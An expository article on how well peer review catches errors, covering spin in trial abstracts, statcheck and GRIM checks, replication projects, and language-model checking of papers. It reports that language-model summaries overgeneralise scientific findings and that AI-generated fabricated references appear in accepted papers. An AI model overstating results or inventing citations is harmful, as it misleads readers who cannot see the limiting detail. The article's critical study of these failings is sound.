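Other requests led authors to delete a sample size calculation (two reports), add one retrospectively (two), add a new secondary outcome (two), or overstate the conclusion (three). One referee asked for a different primary outcome, and the authors refused. Hopewell and colleagues suspect that authors usually comply because they think it will help get the paper accepted. Counts of detected errors do not capture this kind of harm, since a referee can find real faults and still introduce a new one.

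### Registered reports

In a registered report, the main review takes place before the data exist. The authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan, and referees can ask for changes while the study can still be changed. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. Referees later review the finished paper to check that the authors kept to the plan and that the data support the conclusions.

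This timing deals with the difficulty that authors faced in Cobo's study. Referees can have a sample that is too small or the lack of a proper control group corrected while the study is still being planned, but once the paper is finished they can only recommend rejection or ask the authors to admit the flaw. The format also gives authors less reason to switch outcomes, because the journal has promised to publish even a disappointing result, and it makes unplanned analyses easier to identify. The orthopaedic reviewers in Emerson's experiment were apparently more lenient towards a paper when they liked its results, which cannot happen when referees review a plan that has no results yet.

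Registered reports still depend on referees finding flaws in a plan. If referees miss a flawed method at the first stage, the authors will carry it out as planned and the journal will have committed to publishing the results. The BMJ reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in finished papers, most of them flaws in method. There is no obvious reason why the same people would find nearly all such flaws in a plan, although a shorter document and a narrower task might help.

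The second review has limits too. Somebody must compare the paper with the plan, and in the COBPeer study, people using a tool that prompted them to do this still missed 39% of the switched outcomes. An approved plan also doesn't prevent mistakes in the analysis code, miscopied numbers or invented data, which arise after the first review. To catch these, a checker needs the data and the code, or at least a way to test whether the published numbers are consistent with each other.

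## Spin: whether readers and referees discount overstated results

Readers can often spot an overstated conclusion without the data or code, because the same abstract contains the evidence against it. Researchers call this kind of overstatement spin. Isabelle Boutron, a clinical researcher in Paris, and her colleagues defined it for clinical trials in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). Under their definition, a report contains spin, whatever the motive, if it highlights a treatment's benefit even though the primary outcome showed no statistically significant difference, or if it distracts readers from that result.

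### One trial written two ways

Suppose researchers test a heart drug and the main result is disappointing. A plain abstract of this invented trial might read:

> We randomly assigned 400 patients with heart failure to drug A or placebo. The primary outcome was readmission to hospital within a year. In the drug A group, 62 of 200 patients (31%) were readmitted, compared with 70 of 200 (35%) in the placebo group (difference −4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −13 to 5; p = 0.39). This trial does not show that drug A reduces readmissions.

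The same researchers could also have written:

> We randomly assigned 400 patients with heart failure to drug A or placebo and followed them for a year. Readmissions were lower with drug A (31% against 35%). The benefit was especially clear in patients under 65, among whom drug A almost halved readmissions (14 of 80 patients against 27 of 80; p = 0.02). Drug A is a promising treatment for heart failure, particularly in younger patients.

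Every number in the second abstract is correct, but the abstract doesn't identify the primary outcome or give its p-value, and it leaves out the results for patients aged 65 and over. Subtraction shows that 48 of the 120 older patients on drug A returned to hospital (40%), against 43 of 120 on placebo (36%), so the older patients did slightly worse on the drug.

The plain version also does not call the drug useless, because the confidence interval includes a reduction of 13 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

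### How common spin is

Boutron and her colleagues examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not significant. Spin appeared in the abstract's conclusions in 58% of these 72 reports (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%), in the main text's conclusions in 50%, and in the title in 18%. In almost a quarter of the 72, the abstract's conclusions discussed only the treatment's effectiveness.

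Later reviews found very different rates of spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in 48% of the abstracts' conclusions. Eleven percent of the abstracts emphasised a favourable subgroup, as in the invented example. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 78% of 51 abstracts with non-significant primary outcomes, but only one relied on a subgroup.

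*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) reviewed 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, and found spin in 25 (35%). Most of it was optimistic language, such as calling non-significant findings "encouraging" or describing a trend toward improvement. The lower figure does not show that reporting has improved since 2006, because the reviews cover different fields and different people judged what counted as spin.

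Some spin is also mild. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, combined eight studies that graded the severity of spin in trials with non-significant results. About 30% of 474 abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions. Signs of this included expressing no uncertainty, not acknowledging the non-significant result, and recommending the treatment for use in practice.

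### The SPIIN trial

Boutron and her colleagues ran a randomised trial called SPIIN to find out whether spin changes what expert readers believe, and reported it in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, describes the design in more detail.

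The researchers chose 30 published abstracts of cancer trials with a non-significant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion. Ten of the conclusions did not acknowledge the non-significant result. One researcher rewrote each abstract without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and a second researcher checked the rewrite. The team removed author and journal names from both versions and replaced treatment names with terms such as "treatment A", so that readers could not rely on what they already knew.

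The 300 participants were clinicians who had published or run trials, or who reviewed applications for French research grants. Half read an abstract with spin and half read one without. They then rated how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). They knew that the survey was about how people interpret abstracts, but not that it was about spin.

The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35. This is a modest effect, smaller than the one-point difference the researchers designed the trial to detect and, judging by the width of the interval, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

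The ratings were low in both groups, so these readers were not easy to impress. Those who read the spun abstracts also rated the trial's methods as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, and were more interested in reading the full article. They may have sensed that something was wrong, or the spun abstracts may have told them less about the methods. Either way, they still rated the treatment more favourably. (The abstract in Oxford University's repository gives the confidence interval for rigour as −1.13 to 0.05. An interval centred on −0.59 should end at −0.05, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

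Spin influenced these readers despite their expertise in clinical trials. SPIIN cannot show whether that expertise reduced the effect, because all the participants were experts.

### Patients, physiotherapists and family doctors

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, asked patients and caregivers a similar question about news stories. They collected 30 stories about drugs that contained spin, ten each on laboratory or animal studies, early non-randomised trials and later randomised trials. They again prepared a version of each without spin. The 900 participants, 300 in each trial, belonged to an online patient community, and each read one story.

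Another trial tested physiotherapists. Its authors explain in a post for the BMJ (2021) that they used two versions of a single abstract, one with spin and one without. In all these experiments, readers rated the treatment more favourably after reading the version with spin:

| Readers | What they read | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
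|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer researchers and grant reviewers (SPIIN) | Abstracts of randomised trials | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| Patients and caregivers | News about laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Patients and caregivers | News about early trials | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Patients and caregivers | News about later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
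| Physiotherapists | One abstract of a randomised trial | 6.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) |

The effect on patients was two to three times as large as the effect on the cancer researchers. Boutron and colleagues suggest that experience in interpreting research may explain part of the difference, but also that news stories contain more spin than abstracts and give readers fewer figures.

Besides removing spin from the rewritten stories, the researchers added warnings, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cell cultures gain approval for use in patients. These warnings may explain some of the difference in results. The participants were also a small, self-selected group. The researchers emailed more than 80,000 people to get 900 responses, and over 80% of participants were women.

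One trial, the DOCTOR study (Do Overstated Conclusions Trick Our Readers?), did not find the effect. Researchers in Japan randomly assigned 567 primary care physicians to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion, and the two groups' ratings of the treatment did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). The physicians also noticed the overstatement to some extent, rating the overstated conclusions as less valid by an average of 0.97 points out of 10 (0.59 to 1.36).

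The results probably differed because the Japanese researchers made sure every abstract reported the primary outcome, adding any missing information so that an attentive reader could compare the conclusion with the result. In SPIIN, the forms of spin included leaving out the primary outcome or reporting it incompletely. Readers may be fairly good at discounting an optimistic conclusion when the disappointing result is in the abstract, and much worse when it is missing. This is a conjecture, because no experiment described here varied the conclusion and the reporting of the outcome separately, and the DOCTOR study also differed from SPIIN in its readers and its choice of abstracts.

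*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) used the same data to examine which physicians judged conclusions most accurately. The correct rating was below 5 for an overstated conclusion and 5 or more for a sound one. By this standard, 44% of the physicians who read an overstated conclusion accepted it.

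Physicians who had led clinical research gave low ratings to 67% of the overstated conclusions, compared with 49% for other physicians. They also gave low ratings to 50% of the sound conclusions, compared with about 40% for the others. The first difference is larger, so research experience seems to have made them better at telling overstated conclusions from sound ones, but also harsher in general.

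Physicians who had been in practice longer were more likely to accept overstated conclusions. Physicians who had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine did no better than those who had not, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Tsujimoto and colleagues suspect that these volunteers were keener readers of research than other doctors, in which case doctors in general would do worse.

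### What referees do about spin

Referees have the whole manuscript, so they can usually compare the conclusion with the results. *Peer reviewers identified spin in manuscripts of nonrandomized studies assessing therapeutic interventions* (Lazarus and colleagues, 2016) examined how often referees object to spin, using 128 reports published in BioMed Central medical journals between 2011 and 2013. The researchers in these studies did not assign treatments at random, so the patients who received a treatment may have differed from the others from the start. A typical form of spin is to claim that the treatment caused an improvement despite this possibility.

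The referees identified 123 examples of spin, and authors completely deleted 82 of them (67%). But the referees failed to identify spin in the abstract's conclusions in 97 of the 128 reports (76%), so they caught it in at most 24% of the reports that had it there. In 19 reports, referees asked the authors to add spin, and in 11 the authors added it.

Much of the spin therefore survived review. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, a companion paper, reports spin in 107 of the 128 published abstracts (84%).

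As in the BMJ trial, some referees may have noticed more than they wrote down. But doubts they kept to themselves would not help people who later read the published abstract.

Ghannad, Yang, Leeflang and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the conclusions of abstracts and found no significant effect, although authors usually delete spin when referees point it out. A BMJ journal summarised the trial under the title *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*.

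Referees point out spin more often when looking for it is a regular part of their job. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder, has to review and publish a final report on every project it funds. Its reviewers and editors try to keep these reports free of spin. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* found that reviewers and editors had identified spin in 55 of 64 reports (86%), and that authors addressed the comments on 47 of those 55.

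These figures are much more encouraging than those from BioMed Central, but they don't give a detection rate, because the researchers counted the spin that reviewers flagged but not the spin they missed. They also had no comparison group. PCORI's authors may have been unusually willing to tone down their claims, since the funder publishes every report whether or not the results are exciting.

### Overstatement by language models

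Many people now read research through summaries written by language models, which can introduce overstatements. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for generalisations broader than those in the original scientific texts. For example, a paper may report that a drug almost halved readmissions among the patients under 65 in one trial, and a summary may claim that the drug halves readmissions in younger people.

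Most of the models overgeneralised, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of their summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to their successors, but the trend gives no reason to assume that the problem disappears as models improve.

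Overgeneralisation differs slightly from spin, because a summary can exaggerate how widely a result applies without hiding a failed primary outcome, but it is similarly hard to discount. The Japanese physicians could compare an overstated conclusion with the result printed above it, whereas someone who reads only a model's summary may never see the detail that limits the claim.

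## Statcheck and GRIM: recomputing the numbers in published papers

Referees must use their judgement to decide whether a method is sound or a conclusion goes too far. Arithmetic alone can reveal other errors, because the numbers in the paper contradict each other. The program statcheck and a short calculation called GRIM check for such contradictions, mainly in psychology papers.

### How statcheck works

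Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 1.90, p < .05". Here 1.90 is the test statistic, the difference between two groups relative to the variation expected by chance. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants (two groups with 30 people in total have 28). These two numbers determine the p-value, so a reader can recompute it and check the reported one.

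Statcheck first converts an article to plain text and searches it for results in this format. It then recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, assuming the test was two-sided (it counted differences in either direction), and compares the result with the printed value. The example fails because t(28) = 1.90 gives a p-value of about .07, which is not below .05. It also counts as a gross inconsistency, because the printed p-value is significant at the conventional threshold and the recomputed one is not.

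Statcheck allows for rounding. It accepts the result "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055. The printed 2.0 could stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498.

Statcheck also allows for one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and have half the p-value of a two-sided test. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article, statcheck accepts any result that would be correct for a one-sided test. One use of "directional" in the introduction would therefore let t(28) = 1.90 pass, even if the researchers had run a two-sided test.

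### What statcheck found in psychology journals

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program extracted 258,105 p-values from the 16,695 articles that contained tests it could read.

| | Any inconsistency | Gross inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Share of p-values | 9.7% | 1.4% |
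| Share of articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

The share of articles with errors is much higher than the share of p-values with errors because the typical article reported 11 tests. Error rates did not rise over the period. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, Etemady and Roettger later ran statcheck on articles from 13 linguistics journals and also found at least one inconsistency in 49% of those that used significance tests.

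Most of the inconsistencies were harmless, such as a p-value of .38 printed as .37. Even a gross inconsistency may come from a misplaced decimal point. If a researcher types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, the printed p-value will look badly wrong although it is correct. Statcheck also does not distinguish tests of the main hypothesis from secondary checks. The share of articles in which a gross inconsistency undermined the main conclusion was therefore probably well below 12.9%.

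Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). Researchers may round p-values down on purpose, or double-check only the results they dislike. They may also make errors in both directions equally often, while journals prefer to publish the results that look significant. Nuijten and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they warn that a p-value of .06 is more likely to be misreported as below .05 than one of .78.

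### GRIM: averages that cannot occur

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced an even simpler check for averages of whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 5.19. The sum of their ratings must be a whole number, and 28 × 5.19 is 145.32, so the closest possible sums are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so the reported average is impossible.

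GRIM works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a randomly wrong average would fail the test about 72% of the time. For *N* people, the chance of failing is roughly 1 − *N*/100, which reaches zero at 100 people. Averaging several questions has the same effect as adding people. If 28 people each answer four questions, they give 112 answers, and every two-decimal average becomes possible.

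Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the GRIM test to 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained more than one. They requested the data behind 21 articles, and three of the articles they could examine needed extensive corrections.

A failed test does not show which number is wrong. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the average could be 140/27, which rounds to 5.19. In that case, the paper reported the right average but the wrong number of respondents.

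### Why referees did not find these errors

Referees had everything they needed to find these errors. A referee who doubted "t(28) = 1.90, p < .05" could have looked in any statistics textbook and found that the threshold for 28 degrees of freedom is 2.05.

The results show that referees do not routinely recompute statistics, which journals seldom ask them to do. This doesn't mean that referees try and fail. The results also don't give a detection rate, because errors that referees caught and authors corrected do not appear in the published articles.

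Asking referees to check the arithmetic might not help much. The 260 readers who missed 95% of the discrepancies in a clinical trial report had been told to look for them. Boredom doesn't affect a program, and LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) points out that statcheck needs only seconds to check a paper.

### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

In 2016 a project based on statcheck began posting automatic reports on published psychology papers to PubPeer, a website where people comment on research. Two of the papers were by the experimental psychologist Thomas Schmidt and his co-authors. Schmidt objected in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that the program wrongly flags p-values that researchers have properly corrected.

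Schmidt's main example concerns experiments that measure the same people several times. The usual test relies on an assumption that such data often violate. Researchers compensate by reducing the degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value, but they usually print the original degrees of freedom beside the corrected p-value. Statcheck recomputes the p-value from the original degrees of freedom and finds a mismatch. One of Schmidt's papers reported F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053. Statcheck calculated .038 and warned of a possible change in significance, although the correction had been applied properly.

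Statcheck raised 35 flags in Schmidt's two papers, and five were correct. He adds that researchers who leave out a necessary correction will usually pass statcheck, because their numbers agree with each other.

Nuijten and colleagues had argued that statistical corrections were too rare to matter, because the word "Bonferroni", which names a common one, appeared in only 0.3% of their articles. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his own computer. In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the developers conceded that corrections were more common than they had thought, but concluded that these did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology.

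In the same study, they reported a detection rate of 85.3% to 100% and a false alarm rate of 0% to 4%, depending on the settings. Schmidt calculated a detection rate of only 52% from their data and found that 60% of the flags were correct.

The two sides disagree mainly about which tests to count. The study covered 1,120 tests, but statcheck failed to read 435 of them. The developers' figures describe only the tests it read, while Schmidt also counted the errors it probably missed in the others. The table reconstructs the counts from his figures and the developers' lowest detection rate:

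| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent tests that statcheck read | 29 | 5 |
| Consistent tests that statcheck read | 19 | 632 |
| Inconsistent tests that it did not read (estimate) | 0 | 22 |
| Consistent tests that it did not read (estimate) | 0 | 413 |

Statcheck found 29 of the 34 inconsistencies (85.3%) among the tests it read, but only 52% of the estimated 56 inconsistencies overall. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the consistent tests it read. Because consistent tests greatly outnumbered inconsistent ones, these false alarms made up 19 of its 48 flags.

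An independent check gave better results. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) compared statcheck with manual coding of 252 tests. The program found all 29 inconsistencies and raised five false alarms, so 85% of its flags were right. Three of the false alarms involved corrections for multiple comparisons, the kind of problem Schmidt had described.

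The tests that statcheck does not read remain a serious weakness. According to *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024), almost any irregularity in how a result is written prevents the program from extracting it, so a carelessly typed result may escape the check.

These problems affect judgements about individual papers more than estimates of how common errors are. In a sample of 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, Nuijten and colleagues found that statcheck gave a higher rate of inconsistent p-values than the manual check (7.2% against 4.3%), partly because it counts "p = .000" as an error. The rates of gross inconsistency were almost the same, at 1.0% and 0.9%. The estimate that about one article in eight contains a gross inconsistency is therefore more reliable than the estimate that half contain an inconsistency of any kind. But a flag alone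 is not enough to conclude that a particular paper is wrong.

### Journals that used statcheck during review

*Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* made statcheck part of their review process. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared these journals before and after the change with two similar journals that had not adopted statcheck. Their data covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics. Both inconsistencies overall and those that affected statistical significance fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

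Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support. Their study did not assign journals at random, so other differences between the journals may have contributed. It also measured errors with statcheck itself, so authors could have lowered the count by moving results into tables, which the program usually cannot read. The simplest explanation is still that authors correct a number when told exactly which one is wrong, much as authors at *BMJ Open* responded to precise requests about reporting.

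### What consistent numbers can hide

Statcheck and GRIM check only a few kinds of numbers. For example, statcheck could not check either version of the invented heart drug abstract in the section on spin, because both contain p-values but no test statistics in the format it requires.

Even a paper that passes both checks can rest on a flawed method. Suppose researchers teach one class of 15 pupils with a new method and compare it with another class of 15. The first class does better, with t(28) = 2.50, p = .02. The p-value is correct, and the average marks may be correct too. But the classes had different teachers, so the better results may have nothing to do with the new method. No calculation with the printed numbers can reveal this. Someone who invents data and analyses it with ordinary software will also get numbers that agree with each other.

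### Checking references against outside records

Other automatic checks compare a paper with outside records. The reference list is a natural place to start, because language models sometimes invent publications. A made-up reference can leave a claim without support, and a referee can usually tell that a reference is made up only by looking it up.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 AI-generated references to non-existent work in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, and notes that peer review does not systematically check citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 papers with such references at conferences of the ACL, the main scientific society for computational linguistics.

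Some untraceable references don't come from chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026) describes one in a 2022 computer security paper. The researchers checked the complete proceedings of the conference named in the reference and found no such article.

Automatic searches for fabricated references also need human checking. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers. After a cautious manual check, the researchers confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were fabricated. At SIGCSE TS, a leading conference in the field, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

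### Language-model checks of published AI papers

Language models can check much more of a paper than statcheck and GRIM can, including its formulas, tables and explanations. Bianchi and colleagues checked 2,500 machine-learning papers with OpenAI's GPT-5, which first listed possible mistakes and then rechecked each one to discard false alarms. Of the mistakes it reported, 54% were in mathematics or formulas, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures, and 5% in cross-references.

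Some of these were simple contradictions. One paper said the researchers had run 500 steps of an optimisation procedure, but a table gave 1,000. Another described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training. A test of internal consistency could not have supplied that figure.

A third mistake was much more serious. A proof compared a rule that always picks one particular action with a rule that picks at random from a continuous range, using a ratio of probabilities that does not exist here. Bianchi and colleagues report that the mistake had survived peer review and that, according to the human expert who checked it, it invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

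The average number of flagged mistakes per paper at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Longer appendices might explain part of the increase, but the number also rose at NeurIPS when the researchers checked only the first ten pages of each paper.

The checker's precision of 83.2% may not hold for machine-learning papers in general, because the researchers verified flags in only 60 papers, all of which the checker had flagged for a potentially substantive mistake. Other papers may contain fewer real mistakes, which would lower the precision. Many false alarms came from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged a correct formula as wrong.

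Running the checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so the main expense is likely to be paying experts to verify its flags. The checker proposed corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers judged 157 of those corrections to be right.

Less specialised set-ups can miss even basic statistical errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 known errors in manuscripts. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, while Qwen2.5-VL found 17% to 28%. Neither detected any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend.

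Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design because they wanted to count only mistakes with a clear right answer. The checker should therefore not flag a comparison of two classes with different teachers if the researchers described it accurately and calculated everything correctly.

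## What large replication projects say about peer review

Consistency checks can reveal whether a paper's numbers fit together, but not whether a repeat of the study would get the same result. Researchers have tested this by repeating large batches of published studies with new data, and around half of the results did not replicate. All these studies had passed peer review, but the number of failures does not measure how many errors referees missed, because many failures have other explanations and some errors do not prevent a result from replicating.

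### The main replication projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. One of the main criteria for success was a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By this criterion, 36% of the replications succeeded, whereas 97% of the original studies had reported significant results.

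*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) applied the same criterion to 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. According to Orbiter, an online magazine, 13 of the 21 (62%) replicated. The rate may be higher partly because the replications' samples were on average about five times as large as the originals', which made small effects easier to detect.

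The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology extended the approach to laboratory experiments, many of them on cells or mice. Errington and colleagues repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers and published the combined results in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021). Of the 112 effects they could judge by five criteria, 46% met at least three.

The largest project so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US Defense Department's research agency funded. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers examined claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The papers came from 62 journals in fields such as economics, education, political science and psychology.

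*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the replication part of SCORE, tested 274 claims from 164 of these papers. The replications used the original materials where possible, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The original result reappeared in 49.3% of the papers (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). For another 40.4%, the replication found no significant effect, and for 9.7% it found a significant effect that contradicted the original. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

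The replication rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest came from requiring the replication's confidence interval to include the original effect, which counts a real but smaller effect as a failure. The highest came from pooling the original and new results and testing whether the combined effect was significant. Pooling favours success because the researchers selected only positive original results.

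### Reproduction and robustness

The SCORE researchers also ran reproductions and robustness tests, neither of which needs new data. A robustness test applies other reasonable analyses to the original data, for example by adjusting for different background variables.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain the data behind 600 papers. Data were available for only 24%. They tested 143 papers, including some for which they had rebuilt the dataset from public sources. They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value. The rate of at least approximate reproduction was 91% when they had both the data and the code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset. They could confirm the results of only 17.5%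 of the 600 papers, though many of the others may be correct.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies. Of the reanalyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. But only 34% of the analysts' effect size estimates were very close to the published ones.

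The Institute for Replication, an international network of researchers, runs similar tests on newer papers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covered 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023, all in leading journals that require authors to share their data and code.

| Test | SCORE, papers from 2009–2018 | Institute for Replication, papers from 2022–2023 |
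|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 53.6% precise, 73.5% at least approximate | 85% |
| Robustness | 74% of reanalyses led to the same conclusion | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |
| Replication | 49.3% of papers | 87% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |

The higher reproduction rate at the Institute for Replication is probably due largely to these journals' rules. Most of the journals also employ a data editor who checks that the code works. Brodeur and colleagues describe their sample as highly selective and say their rate may be an upper bound.

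The two replication rates are even harder to compare. SCORE's is a share of papers, while the Institute's is a share of individual estimates, and one paper can contribute many. The Institute's new data also included later waves of surveys used in the original studies. A later wave usually resembles the original data more closely than a new experiment with different participants does.

Even strict journals publish papers that outsiders cannot fully reproduce. *Psychological Science*, which runs statcheck on manuscripts, worked with the Institute to try to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. It was harder to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants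 and built their variables. Statcheck can't detect mistakes made in those steps.

A paper that passes one of these tests may well fail another. According to the Center for Open Science, the SCORE researchers found that different measures of credibility were only weakly related.

### Why a failed replication need not mean a missed error

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose researchers repeat 100 studies, each replication has 50% power, and all 100 original findings are true. About 50 of the replications will fail, even if none of the original papers contains an error. If 20 of the 100 findings are false instead, about 60 replications will fail, and 40 of those will concern true effects.

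SCORE's replications seem to have had much more power than this, with a median of 99.6% by Tyner and colleagues' calculation. If the original studies had measured their effects accurately, nearly all the replications should have succeeded. But the calculation uses the effect sizes in the original papers, which were apparently too large. Expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the median effect was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

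This difference greatly affects statistical power. The median sample size in the replications was 545. A simple study of that size is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.25 but has only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so about a third of such replications would miss a real effect of that smaller size.

Effects can also look too large without anybody making a mistake. The median sample in the original studies was 206. If the true correlation is 0.10, about 30% of studies that size will find a significant effect, because significance requires an observed correlation of at least 0.14. When journals publish mainly significant results, nearly all the published estimates of this effect will be exaggerated. A referee of one of these papers can point out that the sample is small, but will probably find nothing wrong with the analysis and cannot see the unpublished studies that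 found no effect.

SCORE's researchers had reason to expect some of this exaggeration because they chose only positive claims. In 200 of the papers, they recorded every result and estimated that 89.6% were significant.

A replication may also fail because the setting has changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to represent a political leader. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered in the original study, and the replicators may guess wrong. They may also make mistakes in carrying out the replication.

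López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies with sample sizes typical of SCORE and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a finding has replicated. In SCORE's real data, methods that combine the two studies rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs. This suggests a fair number of the effects that were judged not to have replicated exist but are smaller than the original papers claimed.

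Conversely, a flawed study can replicate. In the earlier example of two school classes with different teachers, the same misleading result would appear every time if the most enthusiastic teachers always volunteered to try the new method.

Judging referees by replication rates would also require knowing how often the manuscripts they rejected would have replicated. A rate of 49% among published papers would suggest that review is a useful filter if the rate among rejected manuscripts were 30%, but equal rates would mean that review adds nothing in this respect. All the projects described here tested only published work, so their results cannot show which is the case.

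### Coding errors that passed review

Reproductions provide more direct evidence of missed errors, because the people who do them can read the code. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of the studies they reproduced, not counting trivial problems such as missing software packages. In some of the worst cases, the dataset contained many duplicated observations, the code mislabelled who had received the treatment, or the analysis used a different statistical model from the one in the article. These errors had passed peer review and any checks by the journal, though not all of them affected the paper's conclusions.

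The true share is probably higher, because many authors did not provide their raw data or the code they used to clean it, and the teams may have missed some errors. Teams with more coding experience found fewer results to be robust, which Brodeur and colleagues take as a sign that experienced people are better at spotting weak results.

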